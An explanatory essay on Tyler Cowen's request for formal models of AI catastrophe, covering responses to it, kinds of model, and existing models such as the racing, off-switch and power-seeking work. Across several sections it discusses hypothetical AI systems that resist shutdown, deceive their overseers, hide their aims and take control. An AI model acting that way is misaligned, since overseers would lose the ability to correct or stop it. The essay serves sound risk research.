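# Explicit models of how AI could lead to catastrophe: the calls for them, how to build and check one, and their use in safety research

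## What Tyler Cowen asked for, and what counts as a model

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many people who worry about it expect the harm to come from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. They have argued for this mostly in prose, through essays, books and long exchanges on internet forums. An explicit model of this risk is a written account of how AI leads to such an outcome, with each assumption and step written out so that others can dispute it. A formal model is an explicit model written in mathematics or code, so that its conclusions follow from its assumptions by calculation or proof.

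In spring 2023, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, twice asked publicly why the people who expect AI to cause catastrophe had no formal model.

### The requests of 2023

Cowen made his April request in response to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Hendrycks argued that natural selection would probably favour AI systems over humans, and he put the probability of doom above 80%. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen granted that many of his own papers were strings of verbal arguments. But he said he would find "an actual model very useful" in this case, and noted that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models. He wanted the model to assume that people will keep and recommend the AIs that please them, and that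 they can write incentive contracts for AIs as they do for employees. He thought a model might also reveal some "outs", or ways to avoid the bad outcome.

In the post, Cowen also complained about risk communication. He asked how "secure, robust, and validated" a model has to be before a well-known person feels justified in announcing an estimate above 80%, and which professional practice Hendrycks was following when he did so. He closed by offering to talk Hendrycks down to 79%. The joke has a point, because readers of a purely verbal argument can't tell which change in the facts would lower the estimate to 79%, or to 40%.

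A month later Cowen extended this criticism on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* repeats the show's summary, according to which people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, includes two excerpts from the conversation. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people whether there was a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. As best he could tell, nobody had made one in about 20 years of serious discussion. He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models, decide whether they like them, and see how they compare with data. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent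 of the writers who expect AI to kill everyone. Cowen said he did not want to dismiss the idea, and he invited the people who hold it to join "the discourse of science" by showing their assumptions.

Cowen asked for different things in April and May. In his April post, he asked for theory: a model of selection and incentives, of the sort economists write without data. On EconTalk in May, his standard was COVID and climate research, where modellers check their output against observations. Work can meet the April request without meeting that standard. The mildest part of his EconTalk request, to see the assumptions, does not require mathematics.

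The lack of a model isn't evidence of safety either. Cowen had also argued that the course of AI is radically uncertain, and the blogger Scott Alexander objected, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, that having no idea how AI will go doesn't mean it will be fine. Likewise, the lack of a model is as much a reason to doubt a 1% estimate of the risk as an 80% one.

Like Cowen, the philosopher David Chalmers wanted something firmer to argue with, and in 2023 he asked for a canonical statement of the argument that advanced AI will ruin humanity, preferably with premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that people had come to think this more likely because of many lines of evidence, rather than a crisp deduction, and that the evidence that weighed most differs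 from person to person. He nonetheless offered a numbered argument to organise the discussion. Its steps, in brief, are that (1) AI systems with human-level ability in the hard sciences will by default want to kill all humans if they can, unless they value human survival; (2) by default they will not value it; (3) developers will by default scale such systems up until they are able to kill all humans; (4) given all this, ruin is very likely if no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes first; and (5) no such breakthrough is likely to come in time.

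Bensinger's reply fairly describes how people come to hold beliefs, but it makes those beliefs hard to criticize, because refuting one line of evidence doesn't refute the others. Still, people can write down how their evidence accumulates. If someone starts at a 10% chance of catastrophe, the odds are 1 to 9. They then meet three pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to turn up in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. If the three are independent, the odds become 27 to 9, a probability of 75%. If they are the same consideration worded three ways, the odds rise only to 3 to 9, or 25%. Writing this down lets two people argue about whether the lines of evidence overlap, which seldom comes up in a conversation that moves from one intuition to the next.

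More recently, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the same complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the website of their company, Mechanize. They wrote that they wanted to engage with critics who think the company's work will destroy the world, but found no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the AI safety community.

### What a model adds to an argument

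Cowen's comparison with COVID helps show what arithmetic can add to a verbal argument. Someone might argue that everybody will eventually catch a new disease, because each sick person infects others, who infect others in turn. Someone else might reply that the outbreak will end on its own, because people recover and become immune. Both arguments are sensible, and rewording them won't settle which one applies.

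As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, none of them immune, a sick person stays infectious for 5 days, meets 10 people a day, and passes the disease on in 4% of those meetings. Each early case then causes 5 × 10 × 0.04 = 2 new infections. The 5, the 10 and the 4% are parameters, the numbers a model needs as input. The model's structure is the choice of which quantities to include and how they depend on one another. Here, those choices are that the three numbers multiply, that recovered people stay immune, and that everyone in town is equally likely to meet everyone else.

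If each case causes fewer than one new infection, the outbreak dies out. At 0.8, for instance, 100 travellers who arrive with the disease infect 80 people, who infect 64, and so on down, for a total of about 500 cases in the whole town. Above one, the outbreak grows until it runs short of people to infect. At two new infections per case, growth stops once half the town is immune, because each sick person's 10 daily meetings now include only 5 with people who can still catch the disease. Many people are ill at that moment, however, and they go on infecting others while the outbreak declines. The share *z* of the town that eventually catches the disease satisfies

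*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*),

where *R* is the number of new infections per early case and e^(−*Rz*) is the chance that a given person escapes infection throughout. For *R* = 2 the solution is about 0.80. For *R* = 1.2 it is 0.31, and for *R* = 3 it is 0.94.

So each speaker was right on one side of a threshold that neither had mentioned. The calculation also shows how much the town must do to keep the outbreak from growing, which the prose did not. Cutting daily meetings from 10 to just under 5 is enough. If the town cuts them only to 6, *R* is still 1.2 and almost a third of the town falls ill. Vaccinating a little over half the people beforehand works as well as halving their meetings.

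The model could still be badly wrong. Real people do not mix evenly, and frightened people stay at home before anyone orders them to. But a critic can see which assumption to replace and run the calculation again to find out whether it matters. Cowen's comparison is weaker when it comes to estimating parameters. Health agencies can estimate *R* from case counts in the first weeks of an epidemic, but there are no case counts for AI takeovers, so anyone modelling one must rely on less direct evidence.

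### The forms a model can take

Most models of AI catastrophe begin from a failure path, a step-by-step account of how AI brings about a stated harm. Many safety researchers call this a threat model. The same path can take several forms, which are easiest to compare using one example. Suppose two companies are racing to release a powerful AI system. One skips its safety tests, and the system it releases is misaligned and takes control of things that people cannot take back. All numbers below are made up for illustration.

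A *scenario* describes the path to catastrophe as a dated sequence of events. For example, in March one company hears that its rival will release a new AI system in May; in April it drops the last round of tests on its own system; by September that system runs the company's computing centres, and its engineers discover that they can no longer shut it down. Because the events are dated, the writer has to say who does what and what everyone else is doing at the time. Each added detail makes the story more convincing to read but less likely to happen exactly as written.

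A *numbered argument* is a list of premises followed by a conclusion, like the one Bensinger wrote for Chalmers. It helps readers find where they disagree. One reader may accept that untested systems will often be misaligned but deny that such a system could keep control, while another may deny the first claim and accept the second. However, premises in this field are usually qualified with "probably", and readers can't tell from the list alone how likely the conclusion is when several premises are in doubt.

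A *probability tree* splits the future into branches and attaches a conditional probability to each, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company skips its tests. The chance that it releases a misaligned AI is 40% if it skips them and 10% if it runs them. If it releases one, there is a 20% chance that people never regain control. The untested branch contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4% and the tested branch 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%, so the chance that people never regain control is 5%. A rule that made testing certain would reduce it to 2%.

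An *equilibrium model* explains why the company skips its tests. The modeller writes down what each actor wants and looks for an equilibrium, a state in which no actor gains by changing what it does. Suppose two companies each earn 6 if both test and 3 if both skip, while a company that skips alone earns 8 and leaves its rival with 2. Each company earns more by skipping, whatever its rival does, so both skip and earn 3, though each would prefer the 6. A fine of 3 for skipping makes testing the better choice in every case, so both companies test. The April request was for a model of this kind.

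A *model that runs through time* contains rules for how quantities change from one period to the next, and a person or a computer applies them repeatedly. For example, an AI system's skill at deception might start at 1 and double every year, while human capacity to detect deception starts at 10 and gains 5 a year. Detection is still ahead in year five, 35 to 32, but behind in year six, 40 to 64. If people double their effort, so that detection gains 10 a year, deception overtakes it in year seven, only one year later. Most people would not guess this from the description in words.

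A model can combine these forms. For example, the 50% in the tree above is a guess, and an equilibrium model of the race could replace it with a reasoned estimate.

### Would any of these have satisfied Cowen?

*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* describes a 2023 market on Manifold, a website where people bet on questions written by users. The market would resolve to "yes" if Cowen publicly acknowledged by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an actual mathematical model of existential risk from AI. The result therefore depended on whether Cowen acknowledged a model, whatever its quality, so a good model that he never read would not have counted.

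One commenter on the forum post suggested the work of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2022 had multiplied out a chain of conditional probabilities, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Joe Brenton, who created the market, thought that a model called MTAIR might push the market towards "yes", according to *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum comments. Samuel Dylan Martin replied that MTAIR plausibly is a model of how the world is supposed to end, since it runs through causal steps, each conditional on the one before: developers build an advanced system, it is misaligned, it does damage once deployed, and the damage proves unrecoverable. Martin added that some of the inputs could come from more detailed causal models.

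A third candidate, a small model written by another commenter, went directly to Cowen. In it, the alignment of AI systems with human aims rises over time at first, then falls rapidly once the systems can deceive their human overseers without being caught. The commenter thought the model too simple to be strong evidence and reported that Cowen agreed: "cool, but not actual evidence". Cowen did publicly welcome a first model in October 2023.

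That exchange suggests that mathematical form alone was never enough for Cowen, and so does his response to a growth model by the economist Chad Jones. Population is the main input in Jones's model, so growth would become explosive if AI could supply the equivalent of a tenfold increase in population. When Dwarkesh Patel raised the model in an interview, Cowen rejected it as "far too much a one-factor model" and not very predictive. He said the world's effective population had already grown a great deal, yet many fields had become less innovative. Cowen was criticizing the model's structure and backing his criticism with an observation, which is the kind of dispute he had said he wanted over AI risk.

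A chain of probabilities meets the request to show one's assumptions. It falls short of the April request because a bare chain doesn't model anyone's choices. The modeller enters numbers for what companies and governments will do, and no incentive in the model explains them. None of the forms yet meets the EconTalk standard for the whole path, since the last step has never happened. But a modeller can check parts of a path against observation, such as claims about testing practices or about deception by AI systems.

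### Cowen's position in 2026

By 2026 Cowen saw AI as a very large economic event but was still not persuaded that it would end in disaster. In an essay for The Free Press, he saw a clear path for further progress but did not rule out a bubble. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen expected a hard adjustment but no mass unemployment.

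In July 2026 Cowen signed a statement on the economic impact of AI. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and sixteen Nobel laureates were among those who released it on 13 July. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) listed Cowen among the signatories and counted nearly 2,000 within days. As quoted in AP's *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026), the four-sentence statement opens with the possibility that AI becomes "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and changes the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. The risk it names is large-scale job displacement. The closing sentence, which MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) prints in full, calls on economists,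 policymakers and technology leaders to understand the economics of transformative AI and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer it. The statement doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, so Cowen did not concede anything to Hendrycks or Yudkowsky by signing it.

The statement also drew a criticism much like the one Cowen had made in 2023. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, said on a Cato Institute podcast that economists justify such proposals by documenting a market failure and showing how a regulation would fix it, and that the signatories had done neither. He also criticized forecasts of what climate change will do to the economy in a hundred years, calling that research "extraordinarily low quality" because the distant future is so hard to know. Climate was one of Cowen's two examples of a field that had done its modelling, but Cochrane's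 remark suggests that a field can have many models and still have weak ones where the stakes are highest.

By August 2026, Cowen's dispute with people who fear extinction from AI had shifted from models to how they invest. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he told them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. A put gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price; when that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only after a crash. Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who had said he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would be a mistake in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps most, pass through intermediate catastrophes in which the puts would pay out long before everyone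 dies. Because few worriers buy them, he suspected that deep down they do not expect things to be so bad.

The political commentator Matthew Yglesias heard quite different investment advice from the safety camp. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), he recalled being told to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and said he knew worriers who recommend contracts that pay off if the stock market soars. He described their thesis as a transformative acceleration in AI capabilities that carries a nontrivial chance of extinction. They base their policy views on the chance of extinction, but their investment choices mostly on the acceleration. He found it "a little embarrassing" that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, the podcaster Liron Shapira claimed that valuing companies' future earnings on a doomer's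 assumptions gives about 20 times next year's earnings, which is where he says American shares already trade.

Whether someone worried about AI should buy the puts depends on how they expect things to go wrong. If $5,000 buys puts that pay $100,000 in a crash within the year, the purchase breaks even at a 5% chance of a crash, ignoring that money may matter more to the buyer in a crash. Someone who sees a 10% chance each year of a visible and survivable AI disaster should therefore take Cowen's advice. But if they give that 10% to extinction, and expect a misaligned system to hide its aims until it can act, they would expect no crash beforehand and no chance to collect. Cowen may well be right that the puts would pay off in time in most bad scenarios. Checking this would require writing the scenarios down and counting them, which leads back to his 2023 request for a model.

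Cowen has meanwhile become less confident in economic theory. His monograph *The Marginal Revolution* (Cowen, 2026) traces the rise and decline of marginalism, the practice of explaining choices by what a person gains or loses from one more unit of something. Economists have built most of their formal models on it. In *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, Kling quotes Cowen as writing that marginalism has been "in full retreat for over 30 years" in finance, and that the people who succeed at predicting returns have given up traditional theory for "theory-less" machine learning. Kling, an economist, recalled that Tjalling Koopmans had attacked an earlier generation of forecasters in 1947 for "measurement without theory", and that Koopmans's side had won for the rest of the century.

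Cowen's demand for theory from people who worry about AI conflicts less than it seems to with his monograph on the retreat of theory. Machine learning can predict share returns without theory because it has decades of daily prices to learn from, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. Anyone forecasting an event that has not yet happened has to reason from assumptions about how the parts work, whether or not they state them. Cowen also expects varying those assumptions to become much easier. In a May 2026 post, quoted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen is imagining that AI will kill the research papers* (2026), he imagined a button at the end of an economics paper that makes an AI rerun the results under five other plausible specifications. Readers could also use such a button on a formal model of AI risk, once someone had written the model.

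## Why few models had been written, and whether one is worth building

### The models that existed by 2023

Cowen was partly wrong to say that nobody had modelled how AI would end the world. By 2023, researchers had written formal models of at least three parts of a failure path: developers who neglect safety to win a race, a machine that stops people from switching it off, and a machine that seeks power whatever its goal.

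*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winning team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If *μ* is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

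Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *es*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by *ε*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*) and a disaster risk of 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

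With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the risk is 50%. It falls to zero if the two teams halve their enmity, and rises to 80% if there are five teams at full enmity. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when every team can see every other team's capability. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead, so the risk with two teams is 67% at full enmity and 42% at half.

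This is an equilibrium model, the kind that Cowen asked for in April 2023, when it was already ten years old. *Racing to the precipice* had also appeared in a journal, *AI & Society*, in 2016. However, it doesn't model the AI itself. It assumes that skimping on safety brings some chance of disaster, without explaining what the system does or why people fail to stop it. Someone who thinks a badly tested AI will merely be a bad product can therefore accept every equation and remain unworried.

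*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a machine would let a person switch it off. A robot is considering an action without knowing what it is worth to the human it serves. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while she either allows it or presses the switch. The robot's only goal is to benefit her. If she is rational, she allows the action when it benefits her and presses the switch when it doesn't, so by waiting the robot gets the good outcomes without the bad ones. The paper proves that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

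Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, while waiting for her to decide is worth 7 if she is rational. Even if she sometimes makes the wrong call, waiting is better until she errs about 46% of the time. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting at most 9.9, so the robot bypasses anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. The paper also proves that a completely certain robot has reason to wait only for a perfectly rational human.

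*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game to a human who first communicates her preferences to the robot, which then estimates them with a machine learning model. Similarly, if she is less than fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Both versions explain how an overconfident machine could resist correction. But they assume that the machine is trying to help, which people worried about misalignment doubt. A machine with some other aim would learn nothing useful from the human's decision to press the switch.

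Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made no such assumption in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents in a Markov decision process, which describes an environment mathematically as a set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward for being in each state. They then asked what the best behaviour looks like across many possible rewards.

Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so in the other 18 an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid being shut down. With 1,000 end states, it will avoid shutdown in 99.9% of cases. It does so because staying on gives it more places to find its reward, not because it has a survival instinct. Turner and colleagues proved more generally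 that, in environments with certain symmetries, at least half of all the ways to rearrange any reward function among the states favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters in one of its examples.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their theorems. The theorems apply to optimal behaviour in finite environments, while trained systems are rarely optimal. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although developers choose rewards on purpose and try to choose good ones. The model also has no people for the agent to overpower, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

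Even together, these three models leave out two steps on the way to catastrophe. The race explains why a company releases an untested system, and the theorems explain why that system resists shutdown, but none of the three covers how training gives the system its aims or how the system defeats people who are trying to stop it. Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 chain of probabilities covered the whole path to catastrophe without modelling anyone's incentives, and Yudkowsky had written in 2013 about how fast a self-improving AI might grow. So Cowen was right that no formal model went from people's incentives all the way to catastrophe, but there were more pieces of one than he suggested.

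### Why so few people had tried

Asked in a 2021 question-and-answer thread why so little had been written on concrete failure paths, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered some guesses. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, he said, so people doubt that it is useful and write vaguer stories instead. It is also unclear what to do with such a story, and most researchers are more excited about some other plan for making a difference. The work is slow and hard, and someone with the right background will spot an obvious mistake in any story written in a reasonable amount of time. That is demoralising, especially if critics then use the mistake to dismiss the writer's whole view. Finally, many of the people most interested in the future expect AI to improve so abruptly that there is little to describe.

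The questioner was surprised that Christiano doubted whether such stories were useful, since different fears seem to lead researchers to different projects. Christiano replied that most researchers do have expectations about particular questions, such as how well people will understand future systems. He mainly doubted the value of working out a single story in detail.

His first reason therefore counts more against scenarios than against formal models. A scenario is wrong if any of its events fails to happen, but a model with the wrong numbers can still correctly predict whether the risk rises or falls when, say, a third company joins the race. His point about the labour applies to both, and perhaps more to models, because few people know enough about machine learning, economics and security to write one that experts in all three will respect.

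Some people keep their ideas secret. The forum post *Where's the foom?* asks for a simple, concrete model of "foom", slang for an AI improving itself too quickly for people to react. One commenter said he had more ideas about how this would happen but would not share them, because they might help someone build such a system. The poster replied that the people racing to build AI are better at thinking up these mechanisms than officials in Washington, so secrecy mostly keeps the ideas from the officials. Secrecy also can't explain the lack of models like the race model, which contains nothing that would help an engineer.

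Economists who do write such models have trouble publishing them, according to *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* by Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics who works on growth theory. He and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on the economics of extinction risk from AI. Conference audiences received it well, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. One rejection came from *Futures*, a journal about the study of the future, whose editors said the topic fell outside its scope.

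When a journal finally sent the paper out for review, one referee complained that its probabilities of doom were "highly subjective" and lacked empirical support. Growiec replied that they are subjective by design, since measuring them would require past cases in which humanity lost control of a superhuman AI and died out. His main conclusion also doesn't depend on a particular number, because in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction justifies more spending on prevention. The referee also thought the paper was too absolute in assuming that an AI takeover can never be reversed. Growiec answered with a joke about action heroes, but the objection deserved a serious reply. A modeller can add a chance that people regain control. If they regain it half the time, a 4% chance of takeover becomes a 2% chance of permanent loss, and by Growiec's own account his conclusion would still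 hold.

Growiec blames the journals' preference for data, which in this field goes out of date before anyone can publish it. He also suspects that the thought of extinction frightens editors. He later added that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups, while small changes to established models are easy to publish but may be misleading. His evidence is mostly his own rejections, and authors are not the best judges of why their papers were rejected. One reader reported getting about ten papers on the subject through peer review, and Growiec mentions other exceptions, including a paper on AI's existential risk by Chad Jones in a leading journal. Still, Growiec's experience suggests why a young economist with a career to build would choose another topic.

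### Objections to asking for a model

A modeller can choose assumptions to get almost any answer. In the race model, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with two uninformed teams from 50% to zero, and nobody knows how to measure enmity on that scale. But people who argue in prose choose their assumptions too, and readers can see a model's assumptions and change them.

A modeller can't get every possible answer by choosing the numbers. In the race model, no choice of numbers makes greater enmity reduce the risk. The effect of extra competitors, however, depends on the numbers. Suppose each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5. At *μ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At *μ* = 6, where skill matters far more than cutting corners, it lowers the risk from 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take chances in this version, and a weak team is less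 likely to win when there are more teams. Anyone who says that competition always makes AI more dangerous, or that it never does, therefore has to say which case we are in.

Other people think the danger is too obvious to need a model. One commenter on *Where's the foom?* considered some version of foom "obviously true to all experts who care to study it for long enough". Others would skip the long argument. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner asked Cowen to forget the "nine-part arguments" that Cowen disliked. Aschenbrenner argued that advanced AI will in effect be the most powerful weapon ever made, and that nobody yet knows how to control it reliably. If the engineers who built a country's nuclear weapons were unsure of their methods for aiming and controlling them, everyone would be alarmed without first asking for a theory.

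Aschenbrenner's analogy is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but it is less help in deciding how much to do. He put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 5% over 20 years, but the analogy gives no reason to choose 5% over 50%, and the two numbers would justify very different sacrifices. He wanted billion-dollar research efforts and independent monitoring, and thought a six-month pause would achieve little. Someone who accepts the same analogy but believes the risk is 50% might well want the pause.

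Claims that seem obvious can also turn out to be false when somebody works through them. For example, it may seem obvious that an AI able to improve itself will become more powerful at an increasing rate. Another forum commenter pointed out that an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to itself repeatedly. Each round may help a little with the next, yet nobody expects explosive growth. The commenter offered $300 for a model of what separates this case from one where growth takes off.

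The lack of data is a more serious difficulty. A reader of Cowen's challenge imagined someone 10 million years ago claiming that the descendants of chimpanzees may one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. Humans did later reach the Americas, where the giant sloths died out. The reader had no idea how to write a mathematical model of this claim that could be tested against data. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth killings to extrapolate. The person making the claim would have to tell speculative stories, for example about chimpanzee descendants inventing weapons.

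The example shows that a missing trend is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that modelling is pointless, because people have assessed unprecedented risks before. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. No such bomb had been set off, but they could use what they knew about nuclei to calculate whether a reaction would spread. *Where's the foom?* lists this case beside later assessments of whether particle colliders could create black holes or a dangerous form of matter known as strangelets. In each case, physicists had no record of disasters to count, so they reasoned from the physical processes involved.

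A critic in the same discussion replied that those assessments rested on physics, and that no general science of intelligence exists to support similar assessments of AI. That is mostly true, but the post's author thought it an excuse, because the scientists at Los Alamos also had no science of the bomb's effects on society and still modelled the step they could. Physics did not guarantee correct predictions either. Another commenter recalled that the hydrogen bomb's designers wrongly calculated that one isotope of lithium would not add to its yield.

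*Big bang, low bar* makes a similar case from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which NASA launched despite warnings from engineers who had no large statistical trials to draw on. In risk management, the paper argues, probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and experts have to derive them from qualitative judgements. It says this is no reason to ignore them when doing nothing is itself a choice. The paper also considers the worry that a large enough imagined disaster, however unlikely, could justify forbidding anything. It answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer works only if those probabilities deserve some trust, and much of Cowen's question was whether they do.

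Finally, some steps on the path to catastrophe may be better judged by experts than modelled with equations. Samuel Dylan Martin, who had proposed the MTAIR project as an answer to Cowen, observed that nobody uses a mathematical model to estimate the likelihood of a war over Taiwan. Instead, people run war games or ask specialists and good forecasters. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion but not whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb. COVID forecasts combined equations for the spread of the virus with judgements about how the public would behave, and many of those judgements were wrong. Martin thought a fair model of AI risk would likewise use equations for the technical steps and experts for the political ones.

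Another commenter replied that economists distinguish models from surveys, and that Cowen wanted a model. A model of incentives can show how large a fine would make companies run their tests, as in the earlier example, whereas an expert would have to make a new guess. But the model requires an estimate of how much a company values being first, and the best source for this may be someone who has worked there. Martin's division of labour seems sensible for a first model, provided the expert's number is easy to replace later.

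### What a missing model is evidence of

Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten that ignorance about AI doesn't make it safe. He also considered three arguments that might justify Cowen's calm, illustrating them with a scenario in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth.

AI has no direct precedent, so any estimate of its risk from history depends on which past cases people choose. One argument is that things rarely kill off humanity, so without strong evidence we should expect AI not to. By Alexander's count, none of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human relative, and the earlier one died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

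Another argument is that extinction is one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or long dead, and if we can list 100 possibilities, each might seem to have a 1% chance. Alexander replied that this treats every possibility as equally likely, and that a clever writer could halve the estimated risk by making the list twice as long. The last argument is that we should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question at that point, and the virus turned out to spread that way.

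Alexander's replies are persuasive, but he is less convincing when he adds that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. That divides the possibilities into two and treats them as equally likely, much like the list of 100 he had just rejected. He bases his own 33% estimate for extinction on particular judgements about AI, and he ended by asking Cowen for an estimate.

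The best argument for Cowen's request is that people outside the field could use a model. *Where's the foom?* says that when governments faced possible catastrophes in the past, they paid very clever people to model what might happen. Lawyers, insurers and officials can work with such a model, but they will not read a 700-page debate between two bloggers. The post describes the discussion as stuck, with insiders finding the danger obvious and outsiders not seeing it at all. A clear model of even one step would give outsiders something to examine. The post quotes Cowen asking for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or calibration that showed the risk to be fairly high. People answered with Carlsmith's report and two papers on alignment problems in machine learning, which the post does not consider to have met the request.

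The post also makes an argument that Alexander's three don't cover. According to the post, there seemed to be enough material for a model, so people's failure to put one together made scepticism more justified. Suppose you think there is a one-in-three chance that the argument for catastrophe is sound. Suppose also that 20 years would pass without a full model 90% of the time if the argument is unsound, but only 60% of the time if it is sound, because sound arguments are easier to turn into models. Then the lack of a model should lower your estimate from one in three to one in four. If the reasons Christiano and Growiec give would have kept people from writing a model either way, the two percentages are equal and your estimate shouldn't change. The lack of a model can therefore be weak evidence against the argument, but it can't bring a 33% estimate anywhere near zero.

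### Whether laying out disagreements changes minds

A model might be worth building because it brings people's views closer together. The nearest evidence comes from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament and found that experts and forecasters disagreed widely about risks to humanity. It ran this smaller project in April and May 2023 to find the source of the disagreement over AI, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

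The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts on AI or related fields. The 11 concerned participants were all such experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them. For eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates of the risk by 2100.

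The participants' forecasts barely moved. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments made during the project had changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the reason the forecasts moved so little, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

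They also didn't expect events to settle the matter soon. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes could be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two sides by only about 1.2 points. Progress in most AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy were weak cruxes, though they are often discussed. The two sides also cared about different questions. The concerned group wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power.

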